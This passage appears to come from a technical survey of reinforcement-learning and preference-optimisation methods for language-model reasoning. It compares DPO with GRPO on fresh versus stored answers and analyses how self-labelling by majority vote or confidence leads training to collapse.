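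Neither change helps with a problem that the model never solves, because there is no correct answer to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore used written solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem and selected ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it never solved. The model learned from the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems and then trained with ordinary GRPO.

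Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the teacher-assisted method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by an average of 0.5 points. GRPO without the teacher raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B but lowered it by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it also beat the teacher-assisted method on two of the three benchmarks. RLVR therefore doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and results from one model family may not apply to another.

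Part of the full method's gain comes from distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend the range of problems a model can solve. But each round supplied only twenty worked solutions, so reinforcement learning probably did much to turn them into a usable skill. The low starting scores are a bigger concern. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it began at 15.2% on 500 MATH problems and solved no AIME 2024 problem at the first attempt. Something in the test conditions, perhaps a short limit on answer length, seems to have lowered its scores, so some of the reported improvement may come from adapting to those conditions.

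## DPO and reinforcement learning compared on the same labels

In many comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers while GRPO samples new ones throughout training. If GRPO scores higher, the reason could be its loss or its fresher data. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the starting model, the problems and the checker the same while changing only the loss or only how recently the answers were sampled.

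### One checker, older and newer answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues came closest to this design in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a large public collection of mathematics problems, and used Math-Verify to compare final answers with the answer key. They left out proofs because an answer matcher can't check them, multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and synthetic problems because their answer keys may be wrong. For DPO, they paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one.

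The team ran two copies of the model, one for training and one for writing answers, and copied the weights from the first to the second every s updates. In online DPO s was 1, and in offline DPO the copy that wrote answers was never updated. The team ran GRPO only online because they thought the theory behind using it on older answers was unclear. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 50 sampled answers per problem. Math500 is a set of 500 MATH problems, and AMC23 comes from a school competition.

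| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, while DPO with answers refreshed during training gained between 9.8 and 11.5. Refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, as online DPO does. Online DPO and GRPO differ by 0.6 points, well within the standard errors of about 1.2 points. Those errors come from sampling the answers, so they don't show how much the results would change in a second training run.

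The settings differed between methods. DPO used β = 0.1, and GRPO used a KL penalty weight of 0.001. The semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference policy along with the copy of the model that generates responses, while offline DPO and GRPO kept the reference fixed. Some of the gain of semi-online and online DPO over offline DPO could therefore come from updating the reference.

Further runs suggest that the exact loss matters little once the answers are fresh. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over every pair of a correct and a wrong answer (all 15 pairs in the divisor example) and saw no substantial change. Adding the GRPO loss to this version made no clear difference either. Both results fit the close link between the two losses derived earlier. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with groups of four answers, 58.1% with groups of eight and 57.6% with groups of twelve.

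The likelihood term that raised Pang and colleagues' GSM8K score by 11 points had no benefit in these runs. The probability of the chosen answers did not fall much without it, so the term had little to correct. Frequent resampling may explain why, although the starting model and the problems also differed.

### Scores from a reward model

The same team repeated the comparison on 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, scored the answers. GRPO used the scores directly, and DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

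On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, GPT-4o judged the models' replies against those of a fixed baseline model. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.4% with offline DPO, to between 58.5% and 61.1% with semi-online DPO, to 62.8% with online DPO, and to 59.1% with GRPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests also judged by GPT-4o, GRPO scored 54.3, higher than online DPO at 50.4 and offline DPO at 38.2.

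Fresh answers gave a large advantage in these runs even though the reference policy stayed fixed in all of them and every DPO run used the same β, which helps to settle the question about the moving reference. The refresh interval had to be shorter because training became too unstable at s = 100. With 32 requests per update, the model goes through all 1,000 requests in about 32 updates, so an interval of 100 would have meant training on each answer about three times before replacing it.

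### Less varied answers, and sometimes much shorter ones

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the mathematics runs, it fell sharply under both GRPO and refreshed DPO, even though average answer length stayed stable. Offline DPO showed no fall, but the team measured its entropy on stored answers that the trained model had not written, so the measurement could have missed one. Entropy fell less in the chat runs.

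A model with low entropy writes similar answers each time. More groups of answers are then all correct or all wrong, which leaves less to learn from. The model may also solve fewer problems when given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues found after RLVR. Lanchantin and colleagues report only average accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether DPO and GRPO differ in this respect. They tried rewarding entropy directly, at several strengths, but could not keep it stable.

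In a separate failure, answers became extremely short and accuracy on held-out problems fell when the team kept the reference policy fixed during online DPO on mathematics. Early in training, the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so the chosen answers tended to be shorter, and training on them shortened the model's answers. Updating the reference policy prevented this. In the chat runs, answers grew longer instead because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher, so the team chose the saved model with the best length-adjusted reward.

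### Stored answers in theorem proving

A theorem-proving experiment is a more dramatic example of the harm old answers can do. In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) trained ReProver, a model that writes Lean proofs one step at a time. At each point in a known proof, the model proposed eight next steps, and Lean accepted or rejected each one. For DPO, the researchers paired accepted steps with rejected ones.

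Before training, the model proved 52.8% of the test theorems. After offline DPO, it proved 31.3% to 36.0%, depending on how the team formed the pairs. When the team refreshed the sampling model every 50 updates, DPO reached 50.3% to 50.9%. The paper calls this version online, though it corresponds to the semi-online runs above. Both versions used the same label and loss, so the age of the samples is the most likely cause of the difference.

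The offline models' steps grew from an average of 22 tokens before training to more than 110. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that longer steps happened to be valid more often in the training pairs. When training used fresh samples, Lean could reject overlong steps as soon as the model began to write them, and the average stayed at 27 tokens.

GRPO did best, at 53.2%, but it had a more informative reward. If g is the number of goals still to prove before a step and g′ the number afterwards, an accepted step earned

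$$r = 2\ln\!\big(1+e^{(g-g')/2}\big),$$

and a rejected one earned 0. Completing a goal therefore earned 1.95, leaving the number unchanged 1.39 and adding a goal 0.95. DPO learned only whether Lean accepted a step. The refreshed DPO models did propose more acceptable steps, with the share rising from 40.8% to 44.8% under one way of forming pairs, but they proved slightly fewer theorems than the untrained model. A step can be valid in Lean without bringing the proof any closer to the end. GRPO's lead may therefore come from the better label.

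### Comparisons with unequal data or tuning

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found that a GRPO variant brought the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO. Li treats this as partly contradicting the claim that GRPO and DPO are equivalent. The gap could come from GRPO's loss, but it could equally come from fresher data, because the model sampled its own answers during GRPO training, while DPO used pairs collected beforehand. With a model a third of the size, DPO was slightly ahead, and Li ran no reinforcement learning at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

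The gap also disappeared when Li tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter models on the harder problems in MATH, where all five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. Even on GSM8K, none of 19 alternatives to the DPO loss beat ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin, with five runs each. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO but did not pass the strict threshold Li used to account for the number of comparisons.

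*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, December 2025) compared the two methods on four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows accuracy in percent on 200 GSM8K questions.

| Parameters | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| 3 billion | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 billion | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| 14 billion | 74.0 | 75.5 |

The difference at 14 billion parameters is three questions out of 200, or 1.5 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about three points for a score near 75%. The training data also differed. DPO used three passes over about 1,200 public preference pairs, whereas GRPO used one pass over a similar number of questions and rewarded format as well as correct answers. Every model had the same learning rate, which the researchers think may have caused the drop at 3 billion parameters.

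Answer format may be another cause. Li found that the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on GSM8K when its answers were read leniently but 10.7% when they were read strictly. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% in Li's test, so arithmetic ability alone probably does not explain DPO's 43.5% at that size. GRPO's explicit reward for format could account for much of its lead there.

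Mohammadi and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.748 and DPO 0.576 when another language model rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness. GRPO also scored higher on a test of whether the reasoning logically implied a reference explanation, with 0.491 to DPO's 0.314. These results suggest that GRPO produced better explanations, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness because neither measure tests how the model reached its answer.

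### What changes inside the model

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (June 2026), Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues compared how different losses change a model's weights. They trained Qwen3-4B on solutions written by a stronger model, using six losses, including DPO and an offline form of GRPO. They also ran ordinary online GRPO. They compared weight changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated.

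Offline GRPO changed the weights in much the same direction as supervised fine-tuning, with a similarity of about 0.74, compared with only 0.025 for online GRPO and about 0.06 for DPO. The researchers conclude that fresh sampling, more than GRPO's loss, moves training away from simple imitation. But two fine-tuning runs with the same loss and different random starting values could have a similarity as low as 0.07 and still behave alike, so a different direction in the weights is not good evidence of a different skill.

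On GSM8K, the untrained model's accuracy was 94.0%. Supervised fine-tuning and offline GRPO lowered this to about 87%, while online GRPO (93.7%) and DPO (94.2%) left it almost unchanged. DPO had the highest accuracy of the offline methods mainly because the others made the model less accurate. DPO may have changed the model less because it used a tenth of the learning rate and trained on about 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 examples for the others.

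The paper's other test, the 2026 AIME, has 30 problems. Nikolich and colleagues report that DPO scored 30.0% (nine problems) in one set of runs and 13.3% (four problems) in another. Scores on this test vary too much to rank the methods.

### Why fresh answers might help

The benefit of fresh answers is easy to explain with a verifier, because each one gets a new label from the answer key. It is harder to explain with a reward model fitted to human preferences. That model was trained on the same pairs that DPO could use directly, so scoring new samples with it adds no new human judgement.

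In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They tested this prediction with small Pythia models that summarised online posts. The offline and online versions both used the DPO loss, the same starting model and the same human preferences. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a new pair. Contrary to the prediction, the online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 points higher.

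Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. Judging a finished solution to the divisor problem only requires comparing the result with 12, while writing one requires factorising 60, working out the possible exponents and multiplying. A reward model scores only the complete text, whereas a policy trained with DPO must learn, at every token, how well each possible continuation is likely to turn out. The reward model's simpler function is easier to learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then looks only for policies that do well under that function, which is a much smaller search.

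If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and the team found two such cases. In the first, which used two-word summaries, online training added about one point. In the second, the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, so a judge would have to know that summary and could then write it out. Online training added nothing there, although the score could still improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

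The team also tested other explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that redundant samples merely make the optimum easier to find. The gap also remained when both versions had the same penalty for diverging from the reference policy. These controls are useful but cover only one task and small models.

The larger experiments are consistent with the general prediction that fresh samples help, but they don't test this explanation. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, the checker or reward model supplied more outside labels during training, so online training did have more information. The collapse of offline DPO in theorem proving seems to have a more direct cause, since no stored pair could correct the overlong steps the model learned to write. The theory also doesn't specify how fresh the answers must be.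 The mathematics results suggest that a lag of 100 updates can be harmless, but the chat results show that the safe interval depends on the task.

### When one of the models is too limited

The theorem assumes that both models can represent what they need to learn. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when this assumption fails, given unlimited data. They judge a policy by its true average reward minus the usual KL penalty.

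| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well, even against online DPO | Either can win |

If the reward model is accurate but the policy is limited, RLHF can optimize for the best policy the limited model can represent, while DPO fits the policy's implied reward to the preferences, which may produce a different policy. If only the reward model is limited, DPO avoids its errors. If both are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Experiments on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with the policy, the reward model or both deliberately restricted, broadly matched these predictions.

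A verifier with a correct answer key supplies an exact reward, so the left-hand column applies, and reinforcement learning should do at least as well as DPO. The near-tie between GRPO and online DPO on mathematics is consistent with this but doesn't show a strict advantage. The theorem shows only that such an advantage exists for some problems. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the better answer sometimes loses. In checked pairs the correct answer always wins, so the DPO loss keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers, and the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold.

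With limited data, Shi and colleagues find a further advantage for a separate reward model. Suppose an answer has d features, of which only k affect the reward, and there are n preference pairs. In a simple task with two-token answers, the errors scale as

$$\text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}.$$

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model's error is about 7% of DPO's, ignoring constants. DPO loses the benefit of having few relevant features because the policy must also learn how early tokens affect what comes later.

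This result needs a method that searches for the right k features, which is generally impractical for large d. For a practical method, the paper proves only that the error falls as √(k log d / n). The lower limit on DPO's error holds when n is at least about d². At one million pairs in this example, the practical bound is 0.0083 and DPO's scaling gives 0.001, so the theory does not establish an advantage for the separate reward model there. In the GPT-2 experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the separate reward model ranked answers better than DPO. The comparison matters for human preferences and learned judges, but not for a rule-based verifier, because there is no reward function to learn.

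### What the methods cost

Offline DPO takes little compute because it samples answers only once. Online DPO loses most of that advantage because it has to generate and check new answers throughout training, as GRPO does. It still uses less memory than GRPO during the update, because it trains on two answers per problem rather than the whole group. But DPO always needs the reference policy, while GRPO needs it only if there is a KL penalty.

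Semi-online training makes sampling easier to organise because separate machines can answer many problems in parallel without waiting for new weights. With 64 problems per update and a refresh every 100 updates, they can answer 6,400 problems between refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to save the most time with large models, which take longest to generate answers, but they report no measured speed-up. Their runs used 32 H200 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating answers.

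Smaller experiments need far less compute. Li ran each offline job on one H100 GPU and each reinforcement learning job on two, and the roughly 240 runs together took about 235 GPU-hours. Rajaee and colleagues needed about 40 days of A100 time to train the theorem prover, even though their method checks single steps without needing complete proofs.

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, so DPO is not necessarily the more stable choice. They reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients plus epsilon, so with a very small epsilon it takes nearly full-size steps even when the gradients are tiny and mostly noise. A larger epsilon slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset. They also found GRPO less stable when they divided its loss by answer length.

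Stored answers are easier to reuse with DPO because its loss makes no assumption about which model generated them, but the theorem-proving results show that this doesn't make them safe to use. GRPO can also tolerate some delay between generating answers and training on them. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a delay of 8 updates as its standard setting, and also tests delays of up to 128 updates and entirely fixed data. For the longest delay and for fixed data, it includes a version of GRPO that reweights old answers to account for changes in the policy since they were generated.

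### Training research agents on stored data

The case for offline training is strongest when each attempt is slow or costs money. A research agent, for example, searches the web, reads pages and decides what to look for next, often over many steps. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training such an agent online, with 50 GRPO updates of an 8-billion-parameter model, cost about $350 in search fees. The run took roughly a day, at 20 to 30 minutes per update, and its bursts of requests risked exceeding the search provider's limits.

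They therefore trained their own agent, OffSeeker, entirely on stored data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions, then trained it with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The fine-tuned model made several attempts at each question, and another language model, rather than a simple answer check, scored them for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. The two best and two worst attempts at each question gave up to four pairs.

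The table compares OffSeeker, before and after DPO, with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuning only | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
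| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three of the six tests, so offline training can produce a competitive agent of this size. OffSeeker had already reached most of its final performance after fine-tuning, and DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. These gains are uncertain because Zhou and colleagues report 51.5% for OffSeeker on GAIA in their main results but 56.3% in a test of how much text it can process at once. That difference of 4.8 points is larger than any of the gains from DPO.

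The two agents also learned from different data, so the table can't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker. Other results collected by Zhou and colleagues are mixed. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the 30-billion-parameter agent WebSailor-v2 from 28.3% to 44.1% on the Chinese BrowseComp, while the smaller DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need long planning, but only the WebSailor-v2 result supports this.

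Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search fees during training as zero, but collecting the stored sessions also required searches. Their questions needed an average of 11.2 tool calls each, so 33,000 sessions would take about 370,000 calls. If every call were a search at their quoted price of $1 per thousand, the total would be about $370. That is close to the bill for their 50 GRPO updates, and the estimate excludes failed sessions and the attempts behind the DPO pairs. The saving comes when other developers train on the published sessions without paying for the searches again.

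## Labels from the model's own agreement and confidence

Many problems have no answer key for a verifier to check against. Several methods instead train the model on signals it produces itself. Some reward the answer that most of its samples agree on, and others reward text that the model is confident about. These methods often improve reasoning at first, sometimes as much as training with correct answers would, but most of them make the model worse if training goes on long enough.

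### Turning votes into labels

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains on a vote. The model writes K solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer. If a_k is the final answer of solution k, the pseudo-label and the reward are

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a], \qquad r_k = \mathbf{1}[a_k = \hat{y}].$$

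GRPO then uses these rewards as if they came from an answer key. "Test-time" refers to training on the test questions without their answers, though researchers also apply the procedure to ordinary training sets. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the model writes 64 solutions to each problem for the vote and trains on 32 of them.

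In the divisor example, the pseudo-label is 14, which gets four of the eight votes. The rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to the four solutions ending in 14 and −1 to the other four, including the three correct ones. Only one of the eight labels is correct, the 0 for the solution that ends in 10.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls a correct label that comes from a wrong vote a "lucky hit". If a wrong answer wins with m of G votes and c solutions are correct, the share of correct labels is (G − m − c)/G. That is 1/8 here, but it would be 6/8 if the model had written 14 twice and six other wrong answers once each. Lucky hits are common when wrong answers are scattered and become rarer as the model's answers become more alike. In their TTRL run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of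 correct pseudo-labels stayed near 70%.

Self-consistency preference optimization, by Prasad and colleagues, turns the same kind of vote into DPO pairs. The chosen solution has the most common answer and the rejected one has the least common. Each pair's loss is weighted by the difference between the two answers' vote shares, and problems without a clear enough winner produce no pair. In the divisor example, the chosen answer is 14 and the rejected answer is 10, with a weight of (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375. Both answers are wrong, so the model learns nothing useful about the result from this pair. But GRPO directly lowers the probability of the three correct solutions, while DPO does not, because they are not in the pair.

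### Rewarding confidence

Majority voting requires final answers that a program can compare, while confidence rewards require only the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens. Confidence rewards are based on the assumption that a model is more often right when it is more certain. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four confidence rewards. They tuned the settings separately for each reward, then trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with it on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

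| Reward | How to compute it | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the most common one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance between the next-token distribution and a uniform one | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all tokens | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Mean log-probability of the tokens | Repetitive text |
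| Negative entropy | Minus the mean entropy of the next-token distribution | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a total probability of only 37%. An answer of ten tokens at 95% each has a total of 60%, so it gets the higher reward even though the model is less certain of each token. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage but rewards padding, because a phrase that the model has already written several times is very easy to predict.

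Confidence rewards can fail in the same way outside mathematics. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on writing tasks and rewarded it for low entropy in the text between two answer tags. The model ended up writing three dots between the tags for nearly every request.

The optimal-policy formula behind DPO shows what a confidence reward does even without such tricks. Suppose the reward of a solution is its own log-probability under the reference policy. Substituting log π_ref(y|x) for r(x, y) gives

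$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This shifts probability from unlikely solutions to likely ones. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, credits Audrey Huang and colleagues with formalising self-improvement as this kind of sharpening towards responses to which the model already assigns high probability.

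Because the reward applies to whole solutions, it can favour a different answer from the one a vote would choose. Suppose a model reaches 12 through ten different solutions, each with a probability of 6%, and reaches 14 through one stock solution with a probability of 40%. A vote would usually choose 12, which has 60% of the total probability. Squaring the probabilities gives 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036 for 12 and 0.16 for 14, so the share of 14 rises to 82%.

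### How training sharpens a majority

He and colleagues derive a similar result for voting. Let p be the combined probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. These solutions earn 1 and the others earn 0, so the optimal-policy formula multiplies the probability of the first group by e^(1/β) and leaves the rest unchanged before rescaling. The new probability of the majority answer is

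$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With p = 0.5 and β = 1, as for the answer 14 in the divisor example, p′ is 0.73. Two more rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy, raise the probability to 0.88 and then 0.95. Over the three rounds, the probability of the correct answer, 12, falls from 37.5% to 20%, 9% and 4%. The process makes the model more certain of 14 but does not shift it toward better reasoning, because the solutions that end in 14 keep their relative probabilities.

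The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update makes it more probable. The derivation also replaces the reference policy with the current policy in every round. With a fixed reference and β = 1, that answer's probability would stop at 0.73. This limit matters little in practice because developers use a far smaller β. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.005, which makes e^(1/β) equal to e²⁰⁰, so the probability could get close to 1 even with a fixed reference. A real update moves the policy only part of the way to the optimum, so sharpening takes many more steps than in the formula.

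If training on one problem did not affect the others, accuracy would end at the share of problems whose first majority answer was correct. For example, a model that answers every problem correctly 60% of the time would rise to 100%. The theorem can therefore explain early gains, and lasting damage on problems where the first majority answer is wrong, but not a fall in accuracy far below that of the first majority votes.

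### Early gains and later collapse

In He and colleagues' main experiment, training with labels chosen by voting at first matched or beat training with true labels on three sets of competition problems. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, but performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. With the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

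They conclude that collapse is inevitable, though some models last much longer than others. The base model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. A 1.5B Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was still receiving mostly correct rewards at the end of its run.

The team proposes using the time to collapse as a quick test of how much a base model would gain from training with true labels. Across seven models, the two were closely related, and the test took less than a fifth of the tokens. According to the paper, the test requires no answer key, but the definition of collapse compares the model's rewards with the true rewards.

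To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward instead of a vote. For 22 of them, the model became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The model also learned to answer the two corrected problems when it was trained instead on any one of six others, even though the highest reward on those six usually went to a wrong solution. Because the improvement was on the same two problems as before, this is weak evidence that sharpening generally helps on new problems.

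Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through TTRL with three models on two mathematics benchmarks. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably and only became more consistent on them. They learned to solve just 0.7% that they could not solve at all before, and got worse at 21.6%. Average accuracy can rise despite such losses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on 500 MATH problems even though it got worse at more than half of them. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8%, since most of its votes were correct from the start.

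Early in training, the correct answer is often the majority answer at some steps on problems that the model later gets wrong. Lin and colleagues measure these changes with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For the same Llama model, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had fallen. The early changes also violate the theorem's assumption that the majority answer stays the same.

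In its most extreme form, collapse also affects problems where the first vote was right. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting until it answered "1" to almost everything. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, including one point for correct format. About 2.4% of the problems have the answer 1, so the remaining accuracy was accidental.

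The written reasoning was sometimes correct even when the final answer was wrong. One problem asked for the sum of the two values of x at which a curve has vertical asymptotes. The model correctly found −2/3 and −1 and added them to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

### Why collapse depends on the number of problems

When a model gives the same answer to every problem, it suggests that the problems influence one another during training. He and colleagues had trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, from 32 to 16,384 problems. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds.

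Training on small sets did not cause collapse, even when most of the labels were wrong. The team chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was incorrect, and training on them still improved accuracy on two competition benchmarks. Training on the 40 questions of a school competition, as in the original use of TTRL, also caused no collapse. The researchers suspect that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. Consistent with this, training on 512 problems moved the policy about twice as far from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, as training on 32.

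Ding offers a more specific explanation, in which two kinds of change compete. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others, such as a general preference for the answer "1", affect all of them. In the simplest version, each problem i has two possible answers, and the model prefers one over the other by

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

Here u_i belongs to the problem alone, v is shared, and λ measures how strongly the shared part affects each answer. If the model gives the first answer with probability p = σ(z), a vote among three samples pushes z on average by

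$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is zero at p = 0.5 and otherwise favours whichever answer is ahead. With N problems and a learning rate η, the average change in each preference is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F(z_j).$$

The first term sharpens the problem's own majority, and it becomes weaker as N grows because training has to divide its updates among more problems. The second term is an average over all problems, so it doesn't weaken. If half of the problems lean each way, the average is zero. But a small random imbalance grows as long as most problems are undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%. More problems take longer to settle, which gives the imbalance more time to take over. Collapse should begin at about

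$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^{*}/F(a)\big]},$$

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the model's initial confidence and F\* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F. Doubling λ cuts this number to roughly a quarter. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for each problem's preferred answer, collapse began at around 536 problems. The number is close to He and colleagues' threshold, but that means little because Ding chose λ and did not measure it in a language model.

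Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, which compared the sums of two sets of three digits. A version built without a shared preference never collapsed, and adding one back made it collapse, which supports the causal explanation. The quantitative predictions did less well, matching the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network predicted to be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

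Rewarding the network for giving each answer half the time stopped it from always giving the same one. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned another rule unrelated to the task. Balanced answers therefore don't guarantee that training is working. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

### Masking answers and improving the vote

Ye and colleagues prevent the model from directly learning a favourite answer, such as "1". They still reward agreement, but update the model only on the reasoning before the final answer. When they restored a quarter of the usual update on answer tokens, training remained stable. With half it slowly got worse, and with three quarters it collapsed.

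Two other changes make the vote more informative. Each answer's reward is its share of the vote, so in the divisor example 14 earns 0.5, 12 earns 0.375 and 10 earns 0.125, not counting the reward for format. The model also reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer after each pair. Eight solutions form 56 ordered pairs, so the vote grows from 8 answers to 64 without any new full solutions. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full method gained 2.6 points over majority voting, while masking and vote shares alone gained 1.7. Each training step took 59 seconds with the full method and 38 with majority voting.

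Masking also worked on a model with 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.6% and ended at 80.3%, while with majority voting it peaked at 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. The paper also gives a proof that masking prevents collapse, but the proof is not conclusive, because a model could still learn to steer its reasoning towards a favoured answer. The paper rules this out only by arguing that the KL penalty would outweigh the benefit.

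Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to find the correct answer when it is in the minority. After a first set of samples, they take a copy of the model and briefly train it to avoid its most confident tokens, then sample from this copy. If p₀(a) and p₁(a) are an answer's shares in the first and second sets, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

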